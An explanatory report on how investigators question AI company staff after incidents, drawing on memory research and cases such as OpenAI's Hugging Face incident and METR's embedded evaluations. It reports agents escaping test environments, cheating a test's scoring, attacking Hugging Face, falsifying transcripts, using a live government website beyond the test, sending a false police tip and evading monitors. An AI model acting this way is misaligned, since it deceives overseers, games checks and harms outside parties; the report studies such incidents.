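# Eliciting reliable testimony from AI lab staff in incident investigations

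## What does questioning AI lab staff after an incident involve?

Questioning staff after a serious incident at an AI company means asking engineers, researchers and managers what they knew, what they decided and why. Staff testimony is anything a current or former employee tells an investigator, in an interview or in writing, sworn or not. Investigators use it alongside records such as logs, code, transcripts of model output, documents and messages.

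Investigators in aviation and policing have long questioned people after incidents, but the practice is new in AI, so most research on how to do it well comes from outside the industry. Incidents that call for it are no longer rare. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has documented 44 incidents involving AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own with software tools. In some, the agent did something its user had not wanted. In others, it escaped from its test environment or fabricated its results.

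### What counts as an incident

Definitions of an AI incident differ mainly over whether harm must already have happened. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) starts from the OECD's definition of an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a "hazard".

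*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares statutes and finds the same division in the law. The EU AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents", which include only realised harm. Companies have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and fifteen days to report any other serious incident. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on developers of the most capable models, also covers a model that deceives its own developer to get round monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Developers have fifteen days to report, or 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. With deadlines this short, a company can commit itself to a written version of events before anyone has interviewed the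 people involved.

In October 2026, three US agencies (the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of voluntary practices. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator has set on the task or on human oversight. An incident can meet this definition without harming anyone outside the company. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) gives an example. Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there, filing 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August 2026. The department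 processed none of them. Investigators would still ask staff who set up the test and whether anyone had considered that the model might reach live websites, as they would after a harmful event.

Incidents can also surface late. Hoefer describes another Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company detected the tip in late September. Staff questioned then would have had to recall ordinary working days from two or three months earlier.

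### Who asks the questions

Five kinds of investigator may want to talk to the same engineer.

| Investigator | Aim | Power to compel answers | Who controls the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review team | Find the cause and fix it; sometimes discipline | The employer's authority: current staff who refuse risk their jobs, former staff can decline | The company |
| Law firm hired by the board | Establish facts and advise the board on them, including its legal exposure | Borrowed from the company, with the same gap for former staff | The board, as client |
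| Outside evaluator | Answer agreed questions independently | None | The evaluator writes it; the company may hold a right to redact |
| Regulator or prosecutor | Decide whether someone broke the law | Legal orders for documents and testimony, within limits such as the right against self-incrimination | The agency, though evidence may surface in court |
| Independent safety board | Find causes and prevent a repeat | Subpoena, in the case of the US aviation board | The safety board |

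An internal team knows the systems and the jargon and can start the same day, but its members may have to question their own managers. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers the July 2026 incident in which agents under test hacked the AI company Hugging Face. It lists typical aims: to reconstruct what the agents did, understand why safeguards failed and prevent a recurrence. OpenAI brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but it still decided what to make public. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, promised in the headline to cover what the company "still hasn't disclosed".

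A law firm may be less independent for the employee it interviews than it appears to the public. Its client is the company or its board, never the employee, and the client decides whether to publish the findings, keep them private or pass them to the authorities.

An outside evaluator depends on the lab's consent throughout an investigation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes one such arrangement. OpenAI set the dates in scope and could redact any non-public information except the outline of the arrangement. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments. The investigation covered the agents' behaviour but not OpenAI's own investigation process. Such an arrangement can produce good technical findings and still leave managers' decisions unexamined.

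An independent safety board for AI is so far only a proposal. According to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI wrote that several attorneys general had shown interest in the Hugging Face case, but that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate it. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air crashes and other transport accidents. To protect developers, they would let it open a case only when clear triggers are met and limit its investigation to the incident. In November 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a proposal in Congress for a review board covering both fields.

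### Safety and liability

The purposes in the table fall into two conflicting groups, safety and liability. A safety investigation, such as one by the NTSB, is meant to find causes and prevent a repeat, without assigning blame. A liability investigation, by a prosecutor, regulator, litigant or employer, may end in penalties, damages or discipline. An internal review or a law firm's investigation can be either kind, and is sometimes both at once.

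The trouble is that the same testimony is useful for both prevention and litigation. If an engineer admits to having seen a warning and taken it for noise, the admission helps a safety investigator understand how the warning system fails, but it also helps a plaintiff prove that the company knew. Hoefer argues that the more candidly a written incident report sets out what engineers knew and when, the more it helps with both. Employees also face personal risk, because the notes of a friendly internal review can end up with a disciplinary panel or a court. Some fields limit this risk with a safety privilege, a legal rule that keeps such statements from being disclosed or put to other uses.

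### What records can and cannot show

If the record were good enough, investigators could leave staff alone. For the conduct of the AI system itself, it sometimes comes close. Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes of an agent's failure into three groups:

- **System factors** come from development: training data, learning methods, the standing instructions known as the system prompt, and the surrounding code.
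- **Contextual factors** are the task, the tools and the information the agent met.
- **Cognitive errors** are observable failures to notice, understand, decide or act. The label makes no claim that an agent has a human-like mind.

To find out which of these applied, they call for activity logs, system documentation and tool information. Activity logs hold the agent's inputs and outputs, including its reasoning trace, which is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. System documentation covers the exact model version, its training and a log of what changed with each update. Tool information covers what the agent could access, what it did there and which errors it received.

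Their case study is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email draw confidential data out of the assistant. Public advisories show that the software did not filter out the email's hidden instructions, but not whether the model mistook them for a user's request or identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Full logs and reasoning traces would narrow that down better than any engineer's recollection could.

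How much of this evidence an investigator can see depends on their access, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) divide into three levels in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*. A company examining its own model usually has white-box access, which includes the model's internals and training data. A business that deploys someone else's model has grey-box access, which includes logs, prompts and traces of tool use. A regulator who arrives afterwards typically has black-box access, which is limited to inputs, outputs and visible behaviour, and needs the company's cooperation for anything more. At any level of access, the exact text assembled for the model at the moment of failure and the state of the chips that processed it rarely survive unless somebody acts quickly to save them. An investigator with limited access therefore relies more on staff, if only to learn which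 records exist.

Records can also be missing or misleading. Ezell and colleagues note that, as of 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies, but stored nothing for some approved customers under agreements with them. They also warn that a reasoning trace does not always reflect how the model arrived at its action. Tampering is a newer concern. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still lists evidence collection as an area for future work ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the US administration's term for advanced AI).

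Ezell and colleagues list three kinds of information, none of which is testimony. Sidhu and colleagues come closer to human decisions with what they call organisational context: records of design changes, documented safeguards, registers of assumed risks, and the pathways by which staff approve a step or escalate a concern. These documents matter a great deal, but they contain only what somebody decided to write down, and people more often record the option they chose than the ones they rejected.

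Ezell and colleagues discuss a case from April 2025, when OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model and the model became excessively flattering. The company tentatively attributed this to a combination of changes that "had looked beneficial individually". A change log can list those changes but cannot show why they looked beneficial. To find out, an investigator has to ask staff which results people had seen by the day of release, whether anyone suggested testing the changes together or waiting, who objected, and what came of the objection. Chat messages may contain some of the answers, but assumptions are the hardest thing to find in writing because people seldom write down what they take for granted.

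People also catch failures that automated monitoring misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services, 38.3% of which were reported by people, though not necessarily by employees.

### What makes an account reliable

A reliable account is accurate, complete and candid. It is accurate if events happened as the witness describes them, complete if it includes everything relevant to the incident that the witness once knew, and candid if the witness neither hides nor distorts what they remember. An account can lack any one of these qualities and still have the other two.

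An engineer might see a warning on a Tuesday and tell her manager, who decides to carry on. If she later forgets the conversation, her account will be incomplete. If she reads a colleague's summary that puts the warning on Thursday, and then remembers it as Thursday, her account will be inaccurate because information from after the event has contaminated her memory. If she remembers everything but chooses not to mention her manager, she is withholding information, which is a failure of candour.

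If a witness leaves a conversation out of her account, the transcript doesn't show whether she forgot it or concealed it. Better questions may help her remember, but they don't help if she is withholding it because she fears for her job. A sincere witness can also be wrong, as when an engineer believes that something happened on Thursday but it happened on another day.

Psychologists divide memory into three stages, which help explain forgetting and contamination. **Encoding** turns an experience into a memory, and it depends heavily on attention. Someone who dismissed one alert among two hundred may have encoded almost nothing about it, and no interview technique can recover details that were never encoded.

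**Storage** keeps the memory over time, but the memory changes. Details fade and similar events blur together, so that someone remembers ten weekly launch meetings as one typical meeting. Things learned later can also mix with the original memory.

**Retrieval** brings the memory back, but the mind rebuilds much of it by combining the fragments it finds with general knowledge of how such events usually go. Retrieval also depends on cues. An employee who remembers nothing when asked about "the risk review" may recall the whole discussion when someone mentions the bug the team was fixing that morning. Telling the story can strengthen the version told, including its mistakes.

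Forgetting can occur at any of the three stages of memory, while contamination occurs mostly during storage and retrieval. All witnesses go through these stages, but they recall different kinds of things. A bystander to a robbery recalls a short scene, whereas an engineer recalls the reasons for a judgement that may have formed over weeks, and does so knowing how it turned out. Findings about memory for scenes therefore apply only partly to memory for reasons.

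A witness who remembers what happened may still withhold it because of the possible consequences of speaking. Investigators often try to prevent this by offering confidentiality or anonymity. With confidentiality, the investigator knows who the witness is and promises not to reveal it. The investigator can then ask follow-up questions and check whether the witness was in a position to know, but the witness has to trust the promise. Anonymity requires less trust because even the investigator doesn't know who spoke, but it makes the witness much harder to question and the account much harder to check.

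People often use "anonymous" and "de-identified" interchangeably, although whoever de-identifies a report sees the name before removing it. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop, proposed a "de-identified" channel through which engineers could describe failures without fear of repercussion, and listed it under "Anonymous Submissions".

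## What happened when outsiders questioned staff at AI companies?

The most detailed public account of outsiders questioning staff after an AI incident comes from the Hugging Face case of July 2026. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from each other. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat. Three outsiders later spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, a METR contractor from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research.

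### Six days at OpenAI

The day before the terms were settled, on 28 July, METR had published a general proposal for investigations of this kind. It covered the questions that outsiders should answer, the access they might need and how they should share their findings. The agreement with OpenAI was narrower. It listed seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were they in use inside the company or only under test?
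2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they take steps to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate?
7. Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

The first six resemble questions in METR's proposal, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The list omits three topics from the proposal: whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour and could correct it. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's own investigation, the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, and the full extent of the security breach. The dates OpenAI set, 26 June to 13 July, left out the unsanctioned message boards that agents had used in training since May and the agents' continued intrusion into OpenAI's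 own systems after 13 July.

All seven questions are about the agents, not what anyone at OpenAI knew or decided, and this shaped the interviews. METR asked to speak to researchers who were investigating the incident, and spoke to nine "in some depth". It wanted their impressions of the agents' behaviour and an explanation of how OpenAI had assembled the data it was handing over. The nine therefore served more as expert guides than as witnesses to a decision.

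For its cybersecurity tests, OpenAI had deliberately switched off the filters that normally limit hacking by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. METR thought the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but it could not examine whether they would have prevented the attack. The agreement also gave METR no occasion to ask what investigators of human decisions would have asked: who chose to switch the filters off, what that person expected to happen, and whether anyone objected.

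Even so, the conversations gave METR information that the agreed records could not. Several researchers said that the models had tended to build improvised message boards since at least May. One pointed out that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in some cases, which might explain why so many of them followed instructions from strangers on the board. METR reported both remarks, which suggest causes from before the start date, but could not investigate them further.

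METR also first met most of its interviewees when it knew least. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit at the end of July, during which METR interviewed about eight researchers. At that point METR was working from about 80 transcripts of agents' work that OpenAI had selected, and it received the full set of messages only late on the last day. OpenAI invited the team back twice in August, and by the third visit the team had about 1,300 transcripts. The team could speak to researchers again on the second visit, but METR does not report how many it questioned twice.

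METR was able to check how complete OpenAI's transcripts were. On the second visit, it took 100 random messages from the board and searched the available transcripts for the agents that had written them. Of the 15 messages related to the attack, it could trace only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six, then repeated the exercise on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then supplied a much larger set, and METR could link 99 of 100 messages to an agent in it. METR had no comparable way to check the interviews. Several facts in its report rest on OpenAI's word, including that the main model was a research model never intended for production. METR discloses this with phrases such as "OpenAI stated", but a reader cannot tell whether the statement came from the engineer who did the work or from somebody who had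 asked the engineer.

The investigators also quickly forgot some of their own work. They published less than four weeks after the first visit, but their list of the searches they ran on the transcripts during that visit ends with "some other sweeps we no longer recall".

### The dispute over independence

Critics of the arrangement argue that an investigation is not independent if the company under investigation picks the dates, agrees the questions and can delete parts of the report. The company can also decline to invite the same people next time, which gives evaluators a reason to be gentle even if nobody asks them to be. Critics also object to the team's size and the few days it had.

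METR's investigators wrote that they were aware that "we might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in" after future incidents, and that this influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They sent OpenAI six versions of the report between 1 and 21 August. Apart from redactions, OpenAI's comments led to changes in structure, emphasis, clarity and tone.

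They reply that they stand by the substance, and that outsiders gained a great deal by arriving early, while OpenAI was still working out what had happened. OpenAI's staff answered questions at short notice during a busy period. The company also extended the visit when METR complained that its data were incomplete, which a company bent on controlling the result might not have done. METR described the scope and limits in its report, and stated that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted.

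Disclosure is a good answer to the worry that readers might be misled, because anyone who reads the scope can see that METR did not clear OpenAI's safeguards. It helps less with testimony, because readers still can't know what a researcher would have said if METR had asked about the filters. The interviewees' position also matters, because they spoke on their employer's premises to people whose draft their employer would read. METR attributes remarks to "one researcher", but colleagues who knew which nine people had taken part could probably guess who it was.

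### METR's interviews at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic began with reviews of the company's own risk assessments. For a pilot review published in October 2025, METR used non-public evidence: existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. It tried to mark where its conclusions relied on this evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a later exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in which METR had more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier evaluations.

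The largest set of interviews, later in 2026, concerned the pace of research at Anthropic, not an incident. According to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic invited METR to examine internal data and interview staff while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. As at OpenAI, METR received free use of the models but no payment. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, counts roughly fifteen employees instead of fifteen interviews. An investigator may interview the same person more than once, so knowing which figure is right would help in judging the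 testimony.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. According to the report's opening statement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published version. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors speed up their own work. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

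The redactions are more serious than they would be for a simple measurement because, according to METR, much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers cannot interpret that evidence for themselves or tell how much weight METR placed on the interviews.

Reviewers can still publish an unwelcome opinion when a company has the right to redact their work. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day under the same right, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR said it had described every redaction important to its conclusions.

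The investigation most relevant to staff testimony has not yet produced a public result. In September 2026, METR agreed to investigate Anthropic's own incidents, with access to employees. METR's list of updates up to 5 November includes two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report but no report on the incidents. The list is incomplete (it also omits the Hugging Face investigation), so the missing report is only weak evidence that METR had not finished.

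Some critics doubt that METR could investigate Anthropic impartially on any terms. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Gyges also points to METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that houses some lab staff. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the standards for accountants. In an interview, an engineer may talk more freely to somebody she knows and trusts, but an interviewer may find it harder to press a friend about a mistake, or to write it down.

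### Evaluators who stay inside the company

An embedded evaluator, who works inside a company for weeks or months, can learn whom to ask by being there, while a visiting investigator has to work it out. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". It wanted evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. Its requirements for evaluators include expertise in testing advanced models and independence, which rules out owning shares in the company they evaluate.

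In the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, Сизов (2026) writes that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, roughly on a par with Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. It compared the scheme to banking, where regulators station inspectors inside the largest banks. Unlike those inspectors, who have legal authority, METR has no power to require employees to talk.

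OpenAI followed with narrower pilots. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. OpenAI promised them some of the resources its own researchers use, including discussions with the researchers and engineers responsible for the work, depending on what each evaluation needed. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the pilots fell short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give embedded evaluators employee-level access.

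The four projects have different aims and terms. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay to review the company's internal alignment tests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which a team of six will examine whether models try to undermine the methods used to align or control them, and whether anyone would notice.

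The agreements vary in what the company can remove and what the evaluator can say about the removal:

| Arrangement | What the company may remove | What the evaluator may say about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI, published August 2026 | Any non-public information beyond the scope and terms of the work | Whether OpenAI removed anything important that the report does not describe |
| METR at Anthropic, published November 2026 | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic used the right, and whether findings depended on what it removed |
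| METR embedded at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Information in narrow, preset categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture | What it thinks of the redactions, including whether they were justified |
| Apollo Research embedded at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How the redactions affect its conclusions and a reader's ability to assess them |

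Anthropic's October terms are the most generous to the evaluator, since Anthropic gave up any veto over publication and can redact only what falls into categories fixed beforehand. They also restrict Anthropic more than the right it used a few weeks later to remove most of METR's key evidence. How they work in practice will be clearer once METR publishes under them.

Apollo's agreement contains the one published rule specifically about what employees say. As Mowshowitz quotes it, Apollo cannot publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the finding independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

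There are good reasons for such a rule. A researcher may misremember, repeat a rumour or speak about a system that somebody else built, and good investigators look for corroboration before they publish. A formal attestation also makes the company answerable for the claim. But the rule does the most harm to testimony about unrecorded reasons, which is the main purpose of asking people. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team saw a model evade a monitor in the spring and dismissed it as noise. Apollo may be able to find the evasion in the monitoring records. If the team dismissed it in a conversation and nobody wrote anything down, Apollo will need OpenAI's attestation to publish that part.

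Requesting an attestation may also expose the engineer, because Apollo presumably has to tell OpenAI what it wants attested. If only four people were in the conversation, the company has few people to suspect. An employee who understands this may say nothing.

Apollo's access was already in dispute by early December. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to determine whether models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect them doing so. Apollo could disclose this because it had insisted on the right to explain the conditions of its work as an essential part of the agreement.

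### Two earlier reviews by law firms

Before evaluators did this work, companies used law firms. The better documented case concerns Cruise, a driverless-car company owned mostly by General Motors. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits later that month, and the state's motor vehicle department said Cruise had not told it about the dragging.

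Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what staff had told officials. The firm interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. Cruise published the firm's report in January 2024. On the day after the crash, staff had gone into meetings with regulators intending to play the full video and rely on it to show what had happened. Poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly, and staff did not say aloud that the car had dragged a pedestrian. Staff had differing recollections of what they had told the regulators. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, errors of judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that the evidence established an intent to deceive.

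Quinn Emanuel began work within weeks and held nearly ninety interviews, but these did not produce an agreed account of a few meetings. Some of the disagreement may have been ordinary forgetting, but the people involved also had strong reasons to remember the meetings favourably. Although the review was an attempt to learn what had gone wrong, anyone interviewed could see that jobs and possibly a prosecution were at stake. The chief executive resigned in November, and in December, with the review still under way, Cruise dismissed nine executives over its handling of the crash. In November 2024 the company admitted submitting a false report to federal regulators and agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000.

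In the other case, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, and he returned within days. The law firm WilmerHale then reviewed the events for a new board, and OpenAI announced the outcome in a short summary in March 2024. WilmerHale had conducted "dozens" of interviews with former board members, executives, advisers and other witnesses, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It concluded that the dismissal had followed a breakdown of trust between the board and Altman, not concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

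OpenAI did not publish a full report, so the public has the conclusion but not the testimony behind it. Readers cannot tell how many of the dozens of witnesses were employees, what they alleged about Altman's candour, or where they contradicted one another. In the Cruise case, readers can at least see that witnesses disagreed. The WilmerHale summary does not mention any disagreement, but that is weak evidence that the witnesses agreed.

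### How the interviews were done

None of these investigators has published an interview guide or transcripts, and the public accounts leave out most of what a specialist would want to know about the questioning. METR discloses whom it asked to see, how many researchers it spoke to and the general subject. It describes the researchers as forthcoming and collaborative. That impression is useful, but a person who is holding something back can also seem forthcoming and collaborative to an interviewer.

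METR does not say whether each researcher first gave an account in their own words or answered a list of questions. It also does not say whether anyone else from OpenAI was in the room, whether it recorded the conversations, or what it promised about using the researchers' names. METR's investigators wrote the first draft of the report at OpenAI and did not have it in their own user accounts until OpenAI sent it the next morning, along with other material they had collected. An employee deciding how much to say would want to know whether that material included interview notes, but this is not public.

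Another gap is what staff had learned about the incident before they were interviewed. METR arrived more than two weeks after the attack, and the researchers it interviewed had been studying the incident for their employer. By then, each would have known a mixture of what they had seen themselves, read in the logs and heard from colleagues. A question such as "How do you know that?" separates these, but the report doesn't show how often METR asked it. At Cruise, it would help to know which employees had discussed the regulators' meetings with one another, or watched the video again, before a lawyer first asked what they remembered.

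No investigator has reported using these cases to test an interviewing method, either by questioning different staff in different ways or by scoring what employees said against the logs. METR came closest to having the means to do so, because it had impressions of the agents' behaviour from nine researchers and about 1,300 transcripts of that behaviour.

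## How well do people remember their own decisions at work?

No published study appears to compare AI staff's memories of a decision with a recording of it, so the evidence has to come from studies of other groups. Studies of bystanders to a crime are only a partial guide, because a decision at work usually takes shape over several conversations, in meetings that resemble each other.

Suppose an AI company starts a training run and the model escapes its test environment. Three months later, an investigator asks the manager why she approved the run. She replies that at the second review in March, her colleague Daniel told her the monitoring alerts were noise. She says she put the chance of serious trouble at about one in five, but approved the run because the evaluation results were good. She is trying to be honest, but her answer contains a conversation, a date, a forecast and a reason, and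 people misremember each of these in a different way.

### Remembering a conversation

In June 1973 John Dean, who had been President Nixon's counsel, testified to the US Senate about the cover-up of the Watergate burglary. His opening statement ran to 245 pages and described dozens of meetings. He had written it without notes or a diary, using newspaper cuttings to remind himself what he had been doing at the time. The senators then learned that Nixon had secretly taped conversations in his office. *John Dean's Memory* (Neisser, 1981) compares Dean's account of two meetings with the transcripts of those tapes.

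John Dean testified about a 50-minute meeting with President Nixon on 15 September 1972, nine months after it took place. He said that Nixon had asked him to sit down, told him that the chief of staff, Bob Haldeman, had kept him posted, and praised his work. Nixon said none of this at the start of the meeting. He later complimented Dean in a striking phrase about putting his fingers in the leaks, but Dean did not remember it. When a senator pressed him for Nixon's exact words, Dean hedged, then agreed that his version was close. He also insisted that he had told Nixon the matter was "contained", but that word isn't in the transcript.

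Dean remembered the first hour of a meeting on 21 March 1973 much better, when he gave Nixon a report he had prepared in advance and had probably gone over many times since. His testimony barely mentioned what happened after Haldeman joined them. He also placed Nixon's remarks about finding a million dollars for the burglars in a meeting eight days earlier. Yet Dean was right about the main facts: Nixon knew of the cover-up and was willing to pay for silence. Neisser concluded that Dean had remembered the common theme of many conversations and retold it as particular scenes.

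Dean was one ambitious man in extraordinary circumstances, and Neisser guessed that he reconstructed more than most people would. But people also forget most of what is said in ordinary conversations. Researchers usually measure recall in "idea units", the smallest pieces of a conversation that carry meaning. A review by Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin (2018) found that people recall 0–20% of these units after delays of several minutes to several weeks.

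Brown-Schmidt, Jaeger and colleagues (2024), in *Remembering conversation in group settings*, tested 20 groups of three young adults. Two members of a group talked for five minutes while the third sat nearby playing computer chess, and then they swapped roles. After a 20-minute video, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to write down everything anyone had said. Speakers recalled 30% of their own ideas, the people they were addressing recalled 23%, and the chess player, who was in a similar position to someone answering messages during a meeting, recalled 12%. All three members of a group recalled the same idea only 3% of the time.

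After a longer delay, two people may share very few memories of a conversation. *Brown-Schmidt's study shows benefits, limits of contemporaneous notetaking on memory for conversation* (Vanderbilt University, 2023) describes an experiment in which 21 pairs talked and one member of each pair wrote notes straight afterwards. The notes captured 24% of the ideas discussed. *Memcons*, the paper on the experiment, reports that a week later both partners recalled the same detail in only 4.7% of cases. The note-takers remembered more than their partners, but no more accurately. So if Daniel cannot remember reassuring the manager, that is only weak evidence that she made it up.

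Most of what people recall is accurate. About 95% of the statements that participants in the three-person groups reported, excluding their own commentary, matched something in the recording. But in an older experiment described by Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin, only 56% of the statements that people attributed to their partner were accurate. The most common errors were reporting things they had read before the conversation or inferred from it. An engineer who reads the design document just before a review could easily make the same mistakes.

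Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin also report that people recall less after a delay, but what they do recall is not clearly less accurate, because they leave out what they are unsure of. An investigator who demands an answer removes that protection, as Dean's questioner did when he asked for exact words. Hope, Gabbert and colleagues (2019), in *Who said what and when*, note that people very seldom report exact words when recalling a conversation freely, although Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin cite evidence that people can sometimes recognise the original wording when they see it.

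The manager's memory that she discussed the alerts with Daniel and came away reassured therefore deserves trust. Her memory of his exact words deserves less, and it may matter a great deal to an investigator whether he said "it's noise" or "it's probably noise, but I haven't checked". *Conversational evidence*, the NSW Bar Association's guidance for Australian barristers, has a sensible rule for recording such memories. If a witness remembers only the substance, the statement should use indirect speech, with quotation marks only around words the witness claims to remember.

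People are more likely to remember a blunt objection than a routine update, because they remember jokes and out-of-place remarks better than mundane ones. But the remark has to have stood out at the time. If Daniel mentioned the alerts in the same tone he used for the catering, the later accident does not make the original memory stronger.

### Telling one meeting from another

The manager also said that the conversation took place at the second review in March. Psychologists call a series of similar occasions a repeated event. *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event* (Smołka and Rubínová, 2026) gives work team meetings as an example. People remember well what generally happens on such occasions, but they find it harder to say what happened on a particular one.

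In *Repeated Recall of Repeated Events* (2021), Rubínová, Blank and colleagues invited 124 adults to four marketing-themed visits within two weeks. Participants did the same activities at each visit, which were playing a game, judging product packaging and trying out a device, but each visit had 12 details of its own, such as the colour of the game's box. One to two weeks after the last visit, an interviewer asked them for everything they could remember, and they filled in an online form about five weeks later.

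Between 94% and 97% of the details participants recalled had happened at one of the visits, but participants often assigned them to the wrong visit. They were most accurate about the first visit, where the odds of placing a detail correctly were four times as high as for the second, and least accurate about the third. When participants recalled a detail in both recall sessions and placed it in the third visit at least once, they were slightly more likely to change its placement than to keep it.

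Participants sometimes gave the same wrong answer twice. Almost half of the details they assigned to the third visit both times belonged to a different visit. Lawyers and investigators often treat consistency as a sign of truth. It has some value, since Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin report that details that appear in some accounts but not others are more likely to be wrong. But a manager who names the same review in two interviews may be repeating her first mistake, and one who changes the date may be honestly confused.

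An unusual event may not make a meeting easier to remember. In *Facilitating recall and particularisation of repeated events in adults*, Kontogianni, Rubinova and colleagues (2021) showed 150 adults four films of a group planning attacks and asked them to describe the films a week later. Half of them saw a version of the third film in which the usual lookout ran the meeting and a new character turned up during the attack. The researchers expected these oddities to help people remember more about that film and about the series, but they helped with neither. A more dramatic surprise might have helped, but an investigator cannot assume that a witness will best remember the meeting where something odd happened.

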